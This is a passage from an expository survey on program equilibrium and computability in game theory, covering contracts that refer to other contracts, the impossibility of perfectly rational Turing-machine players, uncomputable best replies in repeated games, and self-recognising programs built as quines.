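One can build such a set of rules in stages. The first stage has a single rule, with nothing about its behaviour specified. The second has the three functions from this rule to the outcomes c, d and "no action", and the third has the eleven continuous functions from those three to the same outcomes. Each stage approximates the next, and the final set consists of the limits of these approximations. Unlike any of Howard's levels, the final set in Scott's construction contains every continuous function from itself to the outcomes. Swapping c and d leaves "no action" unchanged, so the diagonal rule gives no action against itself, as diag does.

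Scott's approach excludes the rule "cooperate with exactly this rule and defect against all others". Such a rule would defect against the rule that never acts, which is below every other rule in the order. By continuity, it would then have to defect against every rule, including itself. A program can still behave this way, because it can compare texts. In economics, *Some economic applications of Scott domains* (Vassilakis 1992) used fixed points of this general kind to resolve infinite regress problems.

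### Smaller sets in which every program answers

If every pair of programs must produce actions, we need a smaller set of programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of programs mutually halting if each program halts with an action when run on any program in the set. The paper assumes that the set is finite and contains a constant program for each action. In a program game, the players choose programs from this set, the programs read each other's text, and the resulting actions determine the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a program equilibrium.

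If the set of programs is finite, the program game is an ordinary game with a finite payoff table, so Nash's existence theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, though players may have to choose their programs at random. Duclaux and colleagues also show that for every pure equilibrium of the base game, the constant programs that play it form a program equilibrium. Against a constant program, the opponent's program can only select an action, and no action is better than the equilibrium one.

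A finite set of programs is never complete, because it cannot cover all the ways of responding to its members. A missing program might have supported an outcome that now looks impossible, or it might have been a profitable deviation from what now looks like an equilibrium. For example, if we add to the two constant programs one that cooperates when its opponent has the same text and defects otherwise, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

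A less arbitrary choice is the set of all programs that halt with an action on every text. This set is mutually halting, and it contains a program for every computable function that assigns an action to each text. It does not contain diag, which halts on every member of the set but runs forever on some other texts. No program in the set matches diag even on the members alone, because such a program, given its own text, would have to choose a different action from the one it does choose.

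No algorithm can enforce the condition that every program always halts. An algorithm that could identify the programs that always halt could also number them in order. Evaluation would then be computable for that numbering, which the diagonal argument rules out. A time limit is easier to enforce. If a program that hasn't answered after a million steps counts as defecting, every text is an admissible program. The diagonal program then fails for a different reason: it cannot run an opponent that takes nearly a million steps and still answer in time.

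An always-halting program also cannot cooperate with exactly those always-halting programs that compute the same function as it does. Suppose that some program p does this. For any machine M and input x, we can write a program e that, given a text of n symbols, runs M on x for n steps. If M has halted by then, e returns the opposite of p's action on that text, and otherwise it returns the same action as p. The program e always halts, and it computes the same function as p if and only if M never halts on x. We could therefore find out whether any machine halts on any input by running p on the corresponding e. Turing proved that no machine can do this, so p cannot exist. A program can still recognise its own text and some rewritten versions of it.

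### Contracts written in arithmetic

Economists met the same problem when studying contracts that refer to other contracts. In an early version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2009) describe two states that would each like to exempt the other's residents from tax if the other does the same. One could model this with a set containing all the unconditional tax rates and a single "reciprocal" contract, and stipulate that two reciprocal contracts lead to mutual exemption. Mutual exemption would be an equilibrium, but only because the modeller had designed the set to produce it. Peters and Szentes object to this and want a single contract language, fixed in advance, that works for every game. Celik and Peters note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Forges, and Peters writing alone, restricted the set of contracts to avoid the regress.

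Peters and Szentes considered Turing machines but rejected them, partly because it is unclear what a machine commits its owner to if it never halts. Limiting the set to machines that always halt seemed arbitrary to them, so they enlarged the set of functions instead. Their published paper, *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), allows every function that a formula of arithmetic can describe.

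Such a formula is built from numbers, variables, addition, multiplication, equality, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". It is a finite text, so its place in the list of all texts can serve as its code number. Kurt Gödel introduced such codes to let arithmetic refer to its own formulas. Any coding works as long as it can be described in arithmetic.

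A formula with one free variable x is true of some numbers and false of others. "There is a number z with x = 2z", for example, is true of the even numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any such formula can serve as a contract that requires its owner to cooperate if the formula is true of the code number of the opponent's contract, and to defect otherwise. More generally, Peters and Szentes call a function f definable if there is a formula with free variables x and y that is true exactly when y is one of the values f assigns to x. For example, the formula "y is 0 or 1, and there is a number z with 2z = x + y" assigns 0 to even numbers and 1 to odd ones. A contract may assign several actions to the same code number, in which case its owner chooses among them after seeing all the contracts.

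All definable contracts can exist together because a formula is either true or false of each number, even if nobody knows which. There is no equivalent of a program that runs forever, so any two contracts determine what each player may do, however intricately they refer to each other. Every definable function from contracts to actions has a formula, so it is also a contract. The equation for S has a solution if we replace "Turing-computable" with "definable" and use formulas as the names.

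The missing contract in a diagonal argument would cooperate with contract number n exactly when contract n defects against itself, which means when formula number n is false of n. If a formula of arithmetic with code number k expressed this condition, it would be true of k if and only if it was false of k. So no formula expresses the condition, and the argument shows that evaluation is not definable instead of producing a missing contract.

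This is closely related to Alfred Tarski's theorem, proved in the 1930s, that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true statements of arithmetic. Such a formula would let one define evaluation. To find out what contract m does against contract n, one would insert n into formula m and ask whether the resulting statement is true. Arithmetic can describe this insertion, since it is an operation on texts.

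Some definable contracts are not computable. For example, a contract can require its owner to cooperate if the machine described by the opponent's text eventually halts, and to defect otherwise. This contract is definable because arithmetic can describe the runs of machines, but no machine can always determine what it requires. Peters and Szentes want players to be able to deduce their obligations from the contracts alone, which is not always possible with contracts like this one. The contracts in their equilibria are all computable, so the problem doesn't affect them.

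Peters and Szentes call their contract language universal because it describes the largest class of arithmetical functions that finite texts in a first-order language can define. It is the largest only relative to the symbols of arithmetic. If we add a symbol for "true statement of arithmetic", we can write the diagonal contract for all the contracts in the original language, but not for those in the extended language. The extended languages form a hierarchy like Howard's, except that each level contains contracts about contracts of the same level.

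### How a contract can refer to itself

A conditional cooperator must cooperate with a contract that has the same code number as its own, but writing that number into the contract changes the contract and hence the number. Peters and Szentes solve this with a contract that describes how to calculate its code number without containing it.

Start with a text that has a blank, marked x:

"Cooperate if the opponent's code number is that of the text we get by writing x into the blank of text number x. Otherwise defect."

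This text has a code number, say g. Writing g into its blank gives a contract that cooperates only with the text we get by writing g into the blank of text number g. Since text number g is the text we started with, the text we get is the contract itself. The contract therefore cooperates with its own text and defects against everything else.

Any other contract has a different code number, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium within the set of all definable contracts. The set did not have to be specially chosen to get this result.

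The method extends to contracts that refer to each other, with one blank for each contract. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) gives an example with two firms and one consumer. The consumer values one firm's product at 9 and the other's at 8.5, and only the consumer knows which is which. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and production costs nothing. Without contracts that refer to each other, competition keeps the firms' joint profit at 2 or less. With them, each firm can commit to a price of 0 unless the other firm offers the matching contract. If both firms offer these contracts, each charges 9 if the consumer reports preferring its product and 10 if not. The consumer then buys the preferred product for 9, and the firms earn a monopolist's profit. Szentes concludes that the law should forbid such contracts because they make collusion possible, though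 not inevitable.

Peters and Szentes (2009) also claim that definable contracts, unlike machines, can respond to the function that another contract describes, however that contract is written. Their example is a contract that cooperates with every contract equivalent to a given contract t. The claim cannot be right if "equivalent" means "describing the same function". For any statement of arithmetic, we can write a contract that acts like t if the statement is true and does the opposite of t if it is false. A contract that cooperated with exactly the equivalents of t would cooperate with this one if and only if the statement was true, so it would define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. A definable contract can cooperate with all contracts that are provably equivalent to t, since arithmetic can describe proofs, but this leaves out contracts whose equivalence to t has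 no proof.

### Equilibria when the players know each other's payoffs

For games without private information, Peters and Szentes determine exactly which outcomes contracts can support. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the opponents can hold a player who replies as well as possible. In the simplest version of the theorem, where no player randomises, an outcome can arise in equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff.

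In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1, so contracts support mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the same outcomes as Bastianello and Ismail's conditional strategies. In matching pennies, the minmax payoff without randomisation is 1 for each player, because a player who knows the other's choice can always win. No outcome gives both players 1, so the contracting game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the players can randomise, more outcomes become possible.

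To support an outcome, each player offers a contract that identifies the contracts expected from the others. If everyone offers the expected contract, each player must take the agreed action. If exactly one player offers something else, the others must take the actions that hold this player to the minmax payoff. Any player can guarantee at least the minmax payoff by offering a contract that permits every action, waiting to see what the others have committed to, and choosing the best reply.

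A lemma in the same paper shows that, for any contract c the punisher offers, there is at least one response r that the deviator can obtain from c while committing to any action, or set of actions, the deviator likes. The punisher therefore cannot, in general, use a contract to punish more harshly by matching the response to the deviator's action. In matching pennies, a punisher who could do this would win every time and hold the deviator to −1.

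With two players, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that for each response r there is some commitment f(r) that the deviator cannot combine with it. The deviator could then offer the contract "find the response r of contract c to this very contract, and commit to f(r)". This contract is definable because it evaluates only c, not contracts in general. But it combines r with f(r), which we assumed to be impossible. So some response must be compatible with every commitment, and the deviator gets at least the minmax payoff by choosing the best reply to that response. As Szentes puts it, punishments can depend on who deviated but not on the deviator's contract.

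### Equilibria when players have private information

In Bayesian games, where each player has a type that only that player knows, contracts also reveal types if different types offer different contracts. This can help by letting one player's action depend on another's type, but it can also hurt because a player who plans to break an agreement learns the same information.

An example by Peters and Szentes has an informed row player with two equally likely types, and a column player without private information. The row player chooses a1 or a2 and the column player chooses b1 or b2:

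| Row player's type and action | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1, a1** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Type 1, a2** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| **Type 2, a1** | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Type 2, a2** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Both players would get 3 if they played a1 and b1 for type 1, and a2 and b2 for type 2. A mediator, whom economists call a mechanism designer, could arrange this by asking for the row player's type and then telling both players what to do. A row player who lied would get 2 instead of 3. A column player who refused to take part would have to play the original game without knowing the type, and would expect only 2.5.

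No contract equilibrium gives the mediated result. The column player's action can depend on the row player's type only if the two types offer different contracts. The column player can then offer a contract that permits both actions and choose between them once the row player's contract has revealed the type. Suppose the type is 1 and the row player punishes this by playing a1 with probability p. The column player expects 4 − p from b1 and 5p − 1 from b2. The larger of these is lowest at p = 5/6, where both equal 19/6, or about 3.17, so even the harshest punishment leaves the column player with more than the agreed 3. The calculation for type 2 is the same with the row player's actions exchanged.

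Peters and Szentes characterise all outcomes that contracts can support in pure-strategy equilibria of Bayesian games, and find that a mediator can generally achieve more. A player can reveal less by offering the same contract for several types, but must then make the same commitments for all of them. According to Szentes, the supportable outcomes are exactly those of mechanisms in which all messages are public and a player who stays out can restrict their own actions in response to what the others report.

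The disadvantage disappears if each player's payoff depends on their own type but not on the others' types, and the types are statistically independent, as in standard models of auctions. Peters and Szentes prove that contracts can then support every outcome a mediator can. The players can punish a deviator with actions that reveal nothing about their types, so what the deviator learned from their contracts does not help.

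## Rational players modelled as Turing machines

The programs and contracts described so far are commitments that a player chooses. In the 1980s, several economists began to model the players themselves as Turing machines. Game theory assumes that a rational player works out what the opponent will do and picks the best reply. If this reasoning is a computation, we can ask whether any machine could do it when given a complete description of the opponent's machine.

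An early example is *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, which R. P. McAfee circulated in 1984. Ken Binmore came to the subject because he was dissatisfied with the foundations of game theory. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he complained that one could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, and he turned to computing machines for a clearer account of what a rational player is.

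The approach relies on Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that follows fixed rules. If the thesis is right, a player who decides by rules cannot do anything that a Turing machine cannot, however much time the player has. The models assume that players know more about each other than they do in an ordinary equilibrium. As Rubinstein (1998) explains in *Computability Constraints in Games*, a player in an ordinary equilibrium knows how the others behave, perhaps from long experience. In these models, the player can read the opponent's whole algorithm, as if, in Binmore's image, it were written on the opponent's forehead.

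### The matching pennies argument

Suppose a machine R plays matching pennies perfectly for player 1, who wins if the coins match. Given any opponent's text, R halts with heads or tails, and its choice matches whatever the opponent plays against R.

Suppose player 2 uses a machine D that runs its opponent on the text of D and then shows the opposite side of the coin from the one this run outputs. (D can obtain its own text by the method that lets a contract describe its own code number.) By assumption, R halts on D with some action x, so D plays the opposite of x against R. But R matches every opponent, so D must also play x, which is a contradiction.

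D is a valid machine, and it halts on R if R halts on D. The false assumption is that a single machine can both halt on every opponent and match every opponent that shows a coin. A machine can have either property alone. "Always heads" halts on every opponent. A copying machine, which runs the opponent on the copying machine's own text and shows the same result, matches the opponent whenever it halts. But when the copying machine plays D, each runs the other without end, and neither ever shows a coin.

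Admitting only opponents that halt on every text excludes D, which runs forever against some opponents, but R still loses to one of the opponents that remain. Given R, we can build a machine that ignores its opponent, runs R on the machine's own text and shows the side that R does not. Since R always halts, so does this machine, and it shows the same side to everybody. R therefore loses to an opponent that behaves exactly like "always heads" or "always tails".

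### When a machine gives no answer

If R may run forever, the game again needs a convention for machines that never halt. Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which is played if the player's machine never halts or if its output is not an available action. He calls this assumption arbitrary, and it determines who can be rational. If both defaults in matching pennies are heads, the copying machine wins every time for player 1. It copies the opponent's choice if the opponent's machine shows a coin, and if that machine runs forever, the copying machine does too, so both players play heads. If player 2's default is tails instead, D wins every time for player 2, and no machine is perfect for player 1.

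Rubinstein shows that, in general, if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, each player has a machine that gives a best reply to every opposing machine. His example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. They get 2 and 1 if both play a, 1 and 2 if both play b, and nothing otherwise. If both defaults are b, the copying machine gives either player a best reply to every opposing machine, but no machine does this if the defaults differ.

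The difficulty isn't limited to games such as matching pennies, which have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In another of Rubinstein's examples, player 1 has a third action, c, and both defaults are b:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Both players choosing a is an equilibrium. Player 1's best reply is a against a, and c against b. A perfect machine for player 1 would therefore have to play c whenever the opponent runs forever, but it has no general way to detect this. Player 2 can exploit this with a machine that runs player 1's machine, plays b if the result is a, and plays a if the result is c, so that player 1 never gives the best reply. Player 2's machine is less sensible than D, though, because when player 1 plays a, it plays b and gets 2, although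 a would give it 3.

### What counts as a rational machine

McAfee's best-known contribution is an example of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, McAfee described an algorithm that always gives an answer, cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with a machine that defects against it. J. V. Howard found the same solution independently and wrote it in BASIC, while McAfee expressed it as a formula of computability theory. Like the earlier conditional cooperators, this machine is a rational choice if the opponent has chosen it too. But cooperating with its copy is not a best reply, because defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff, 3. Rubinstein distinguishes between rationality in choosing a machine and rationality in choosing an action. The matching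 pennies argument is about choosing an action, so McAfee's example does not conflict with it.

Binmore held a player's reasoning to the standard that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He suggested that Turing machines could exchange their code numbers before playing. He thought that a theory that prepares players only for opponents who reason as they do would make them like the bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play was correct and the opponents' play was not. The matching pennies argument shows that no machine can meet Binmore's standard against every opponent in every game. In response, Binmore changed the subject of a theory of rationality from the choices that perfect reasoners would make to how a computing player arrives at a choice.

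As LaVictoire and colleagues note, Binmore nevertheless rejected cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. This fits his standard, since defecting is the best reply to either action, which makes "always defect" a perfect machine for this game without any need for prediction. McAfee's machine, by contrast, cooperates with a copy that cooperates, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. Binmore also could not accept Rapoport's argument that two rational players must reach the same decision, because he denied that a player may assume the opponent reasons as they do.

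Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, locate the error in Rapoport's argument more precisely. Two rational players act alike because both defect, but a player who considers cooperating is considering departing from rational play and cannot assume that the opponent would do the same. This reply is convincing when the opponent's action is fixed. If the opponent's machine reads the text of the player's machine, however, changing that text can change the opponent's action, and a person choosing which machine to submit has to take that into account. Binmore's verdict therefore holds for the choice of an action but not for the choice of a machine.

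*Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) studies Turing machines that receive all the relevant information and must then play a game given by a payoff table. A machine plays rationally here if it chooses the correct strategy given the opponent's choice, and Anderlini proves that no machine always does so. He shows that this remains true even if the only opponents considered are themselves trying to maximise their payoffs. Matching pennies suggests why, since D does the opposite of what its opponent does, and player 2 ought to do the same to maximise its payoff.

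Anderlini also builds a model of knowledge, in which the impossibility comes from the fact that one cannot always decide whether a player is rational. Another game from Rubinstein shows why a player might need to know this:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

Player 2 does better by playing a, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 should play a if player 2 is rational enough to see this, and b otherwise. We can write a program for player 2 that always plays a if and only if a given machine never halts on a given input, using a construction like the earlier one for programs that compute the same function. A general test for programs that always play the rational action would therefore solve the halting problem. Player 1 could handle this particular program by running it, but running the opponent is not safe in general, because the opponent may be running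 player 1.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, looks for conditions under which rational play is possible. The players use algorithms that are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Canning shows that players can act rationally if the games are restricted to a natural class of solvable ones and the opponents to those who use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium of the base game, because each rational player's action is a best reply to the other's. The restriction on games is essential because in matching pennies no two definite actions are best replies to each other, so the players cannot both be rational in this sense, whatever their algorithms.

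Canning also considers other domains, each a collection of games and opposing algorithms. Rational play is possible on many of them, but each requires its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. Restricting the domain also largely determines which equilibrium is selected. In the Battle of the Sexes, players who always play a are rational among themselves, and so are players who always play b, but a player who always plays a gets 0 against one who always plays b. We therefore can't predict which equilibrium two rational players will reach without also knowing which opponents their algorithms suit.

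A similar problem arises if players reason by proof instead of running machines. In Ewerhart's *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory* (1997), a player excludes an opponent's strategy only if arithmetic proves that the opponent will not use it, given that the opponent is rational in the same sense. Whether a strategy is rational can then depend on there being no proof that rules out another strategy. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, standard arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that any statement is unprovable. Ewerhart applies this to a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. Backward induction, which works from the last move to the first, prescribes a single path through the game, but whether a rational player may leave that path is undecidable. Ewerhart's remedy is to give each player a private model of the opponents,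 so that the assumption of rationality no longer refers to itself.

### Computable strategies without computable best replies

The difficulty so far has been finding one machine that replies well to every opponent. Against any one program in a one-shot game, some program gets the highest payoff any program can get, because the game has only finitely many payoffs. Replying to a single program is harder in infinitely repeated games, where a strategy maps each finite history of play to the next action. A strategy is computable if a Turing machine can carry it out. The players see each other's past actions but not each other's program texts. The computable strategies are closed under best reply if every computable strategy that has a best reply has a computable one.

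Nachbar and Zame (1996) showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some computable strategies have no computable best reply in a large class of games with discounted payoffs, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their work followed earlier research on finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best reply that an automaton can play, but finding that reply may be too hard for any automaton. A Turing machine can always find it, so Nachbar and Zame examined whether modelling the players as Turing machines would remove the problem.

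Discounting multiplies each round's payoff by a constant factor below 1 once for every earlier round, so distant rounds count for very little. With a fixed factor, some program therefore comes as close as we like to the best payoff by following the best reply for a large finite number of rounds, using a stored list of actions, and then doing anything. Nachbar and Zame exclude only an exactly optimal program. The lack of such a program also matters for learning, because a player whose beliefs cover only computable strategies may have best replies that are not computable, which is a form of the grain of truth problem.

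If the payoff is instead the long-run average, the loss can be much larger. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses a strategy that gives its opponent, player 1, an endless series of tests. When the construction is applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Turing machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and test t takes place in round 2ᵗ. In that round, player 1 must cooperate if machine t halts on input t with output 0, must defect if it halts with any other output, and may do either if it never halts.

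Player 2 does not need to know the right answer at the time of the test. As the game goes on, player 2 runs the machines for more and more steps, and whenever one halts, checks what player 1 did in the corresponding test. If player 2 finds a wrong answer, it defects forever. Until then, it cooperates as long as player 1 cooperates in the rounds between tests. Each round requires a finite amount of work, so the strategy is computable.

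If player 1 answers every test correctly and cooperates in all other rounds, it gets an average payoff of 2, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. No program can answer every test correctly. If one could, we could build a machine that, on input t, simulates the game up to round 2ᵗ and outputs 1 if player 1 cooperates in that round and 0 if player 1 defects. This machine has some number k, and it halts on input k. If it outputs 0, the correct answer to test k was to cooperate, but player 1 defected. If it outputs 1, the correct answer was to defect, but player 1 cooperated. So every program fails some test that player 2 eventually marks, and its long-run average is at most 1.

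Dargaj and Simonsen also determine which games allow this. If player 1 has at least two actions, player 2 has a computable strategy to which player 1 has a best reply but no computable best reply exactly when some outcome of the base game gives player 1 more than the minmax payoff, calculated without randomisation. Their first theorem omits the condition on the number of actions, which is necessary because a player with one action has only one strategy. Their result on equilibria includes it. Reading through the payoff table once is enough to check the payoff condition. The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies it, since player 1 can get 3 and the minmax payoff is 1.

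Matching pennies does not satisfy the condition, because both numbers are 1. The one-shot game has no perfect machine, but this problem does not carry over to the repeated game. Player 1 can run player 2's strategy on the history so far, see the next coin and match it. Player 2's strategy depends only on past actions, not on player 1's program, so the circularity that made R fail does not arise.

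The same condition also allows strategies with no best reply. Suppose that player 2 defects until player 1 first defects, in round t. After that, player 2 defects in every round whose number is a multiple of t + 1 and cooperates in the others. If player 1 keeps defecting from round t on, player 1's average payoff is (3t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 2 for t = 1 and 2.8 for t = 9. Waiting longer to defect always gives a higher average, but never defecting gives 0. No strategy is optimal for player 1, not even an uncomputable one, so the problem does not come from limits on computation.

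Computability limits a player's ability to reply to some strategies, but the players can still reach the same payoffs in the repeated game with others. Dargaj and Simonsen restate a folk theorem for long-run averages, adding that the strategies can be computable. If the players can reach a pair of rational-number payoffs by mixing outcomes over time, and the pair gives each player at least the minmax payoff, then some equilibrium between two computable strategies yields those payoffs.

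### Backward induction that no algorithm can carry out

Games without repetition can also have uncomputable solutions if the players have infinitely many actions. Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*, calls a solution playable if an algorithm can find it, and constructs a two-stage game whose payoffs are computable but whose backward induction solutions are not. Player 1 chooses a number x, then player 2 sees x and chooses a number y. Each wants to minimise their own loss. Player 2's loss is x if y is the code of a complete, halting run of machine x on input x, and x + y + 1 otherwise.

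The cost of a given pair is easy to calculate, since a machine can check whether y records a halting run of machine x on input x. If machine x halts on x, player 2's best reply is the code of the run, at a cost of x. If it does not halt, the best reply is 0, at a cost of x + 1. A program that always found the best reply would therefore solve the halting problem, because one could check whether its reply to x records a halting run. The argument needs infinitely many possible replies, because with finitely many player 2 could compare all the costs.

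Tashiro contrasts this with Nash equilibrium. Player 1's costs follow the same formula with x and y exchanged, and an algorithm can determine whether a given pair of numbers is an equilibrium. The pair (0, 0), for example, is one. These are equilibria of a version in which each player chooses a number without seeing the other's, so the comparison is less direct than it seems. But the two-stage game also has a computable Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 replies to every number with 0. A Nash equilibrium requires player 2's rule to give a best reply only to the number player 1 chooses, whereas backward induction requires a best reply to every number.

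Tashiro's model was a win-lose game that Michael Rabin published in 1957. Player 1 chooses x, player 2 sees it and chooses y, and player 1 then chooses z. Player 1 wins if h(z) = x + y, where h is a fixed computable function. Rabin chose an h whose outputs miss infinitely many numbers, but no machine can list infinitely many of the missed numbers without including a wrong one. Player 2 can always win, since for each x some missed number is at least as large as x. But no program can compute a winning reply to every x, because it would give a missed number x + y each time and so could be used to list infinitely many of them.

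### Are the opponents contrived?

A natural objection is that these results depend on opponents nobody would meet. A player who sets tests about halting machines seems designed to make a theory fail, and we may learn little about rational behaviour from being unable to beat such a player.

The objection fails in matching pennies, because D pursues player 2's interests. Rabin's and Tashiro's games have artificial payoffs, but they don't need strange opponents either, because player 2 must solve an uncomputable problem whatever kind of player moved first.

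In 1994, Vicki Knoblauch proved that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with long-run average payoffs has a computable strategy without a computable best reply. This was the earliest such result for long-run averages, but it did not show that the strategy belonged to any equilibrium, so a player might have had to sacrifice their own payoff to use it. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, the strategies in Nachbar and Zame's theorem form subgame-perfect equilibria, in which neither player could gain by switching strategies after any history, including histories that the equilibrium would never produce. Dargaj and Simonsen prove a similar result for long-run averages. If player 1 has at least two actions, a Nash equilibrium can contain a computable strategy without a computable best reply exactly when some equilibrium of the repeated game gives player 1 more than the minmax payoff.

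This answers part of the objection. Setting the tests is a best reply to an opponent who passes them all, but no machine does. If both players are machines, the one who sets the tests eventually finds a wrong answer and starts to defect. If the punished machine defects in return, they then get 1 each, when they could have averaged 2 each by cooperating. A player who expects to meet only machines therefore has little reason to set such tests.

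*Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, addresses another version of the objection, that the difficult strategies might require absurd amounts of computation or punish a player forever for one early mistake. The paper calls strategies that punish in this way vengeful. To allow for them, it gives the player a grace period, a finite number of opening rounds in which to learn about the opponent, and then compares the player only with strategies that made the same opening moves. Even so, there is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to which no program gives a nearly optimal reply, and it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work per round grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player, every program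 falls short of the optimum by at least 1. In repeated matching pennies, by contrast, a single program replies optimally to every polynomial-time strategy.

Rubinstein doubts that the absence of a perfectly rational machine is a good reason to study bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, memory and observation. Fortnow and Whang give an example in which such a limit matters long before computability does. An automaton defects until its opponent has played a particular sequence of moves. It then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects, and starts again if the opponent cooperates. A player who knows the sequence can easily compute the best reply, which is to play the sequence once and then defect forever. But a player who doesn't know it has to search. For every strategy the player might use, there is an automaton with n states whose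 sequence the player does not complete in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. With 31 states, that is more than a billion rounds.

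## Programs that recognise their own text

No machine can reply well to every opponent in games such as matching pennies, but cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires much less. A program can compare the opponent's text with its own and cooperate only if the two are the same. It doesn't need to work out what the opponent does, and the comparison always ends because both texts are finite. Later papers call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical copies.

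### How a program can contain its own text

The program needs its own text in order to make the comparison. It can obtain the text in the same way that a contract describes its own code number, by storing a template with a blank and filling the blank with the template itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is a version for the Prisoner's Dilemma in pseudocode, in which a line break counts as a space:

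```
T := "T := □; M := T with its first □ filled by T in quotes; if OPPONENT = M then c else d";
M := T with its first □ filled by T in quotes;
if OPPONENT = M then c else d
```

The first line stores the template T, in which □ marks the blank. The second line puts T, in quotation marks, into the blank and stores the result as M. M is therefore the text of the whole program, because it consists of the complete first line followed by the other two. The third line compares M with the opponent's text.

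Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that this method works for every computable task. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* states the theorem as follows: for every computable function f of two inputs, there is a program e that outputs f(e, x) on every input x. So any program can use its own text as if it were an extra input.

To prove this, for any program u with two inputs, let g(u) be the program that takes one input x and runs u on the pair (u, x). A machine can easily write the text of g(u) from u. Now let v be the program that takes a pair (u, x) and computes f(g(u), x), and let e be g(v). On input x, program e runs v on the pair (v, x), which gives f(g(v), x) = f(e, x). To get the self-recognising program, let f(u, x) be c if x = u and d otherwise. Then e outputs c when its input is e and d otherwise.

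Two copies of the program form an equilibrium for the same reason two conditional cooperators do. Each player gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. This holds whatever other programs are available, as long as a program that never answers earns its owner at most 2.

### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

In the 1980s, McAfee and J. V. Howard found algorithms that recognise their own copies. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), Howard traces the idea of games between programs to Robert Axelrod's tournaments, held around 1980. Programs in these tournaments played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and against their own copies, typically for about 200 rounds. They had access to an opponent's past moves but not to its text. Howard let programs read each other's text, which made cooperation possible in a single round. *Program equilibrium*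 (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) describes Howard's BASIC program, which prints "Same Program" if its input is identical to its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

Howard also considered the objection that two players with the same program may in effect be one individual, in which case nobody is really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection is stronger if the programs are the players than if two people submit them. Two people have separate payoffs and each could have submitted a different program, which is enough for the equilibrium argument.

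Rubinstein described self-recognising algorithms in words in 1998. Wärneryd also lists Vulkan (2001) among those who argued that programs can recognise their copies and so cooperate conditionally. He sees important uses for the idea in automated trade.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz extends the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to all finite games. He starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program decides whether to open its owner's private disk space to the public. Both owners do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed.

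### The program game

For a base game with two players and finitely many actions, Tennenholtz's program game works as follows. Player 1 chooses a program p₁ and player 2 a program p₂ from fixed sets of programs. Each program can read both texts and returns a mixed action, which is a probability for each action of its owner. The computer draws the two actions independently. Let U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) be the resulting expected payoffs. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if

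U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q of player 1, and
U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, q) for every program q of player 2.

The equilibrium depends on the set of programs, so Tennenholtz specifies a formal language. Its programs can store values, compare texts and choose between instructions, but they have no loops, so they always halt. Checking whether a text is admissible therefore doesn't require solving the halting problem. A program with a built-in name for its own text doesn't need a quine. The programs compare each other's texts without running them, so they cannot follow the diagonal instruction to do the opposite of what the opponent does against itself.

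Tennenholtz gives a player who submits a faulty text a payoff worse than any in the base game. The computer can store probabilities only to a limited number of digits, so the programs can only approximate some mixed actions.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

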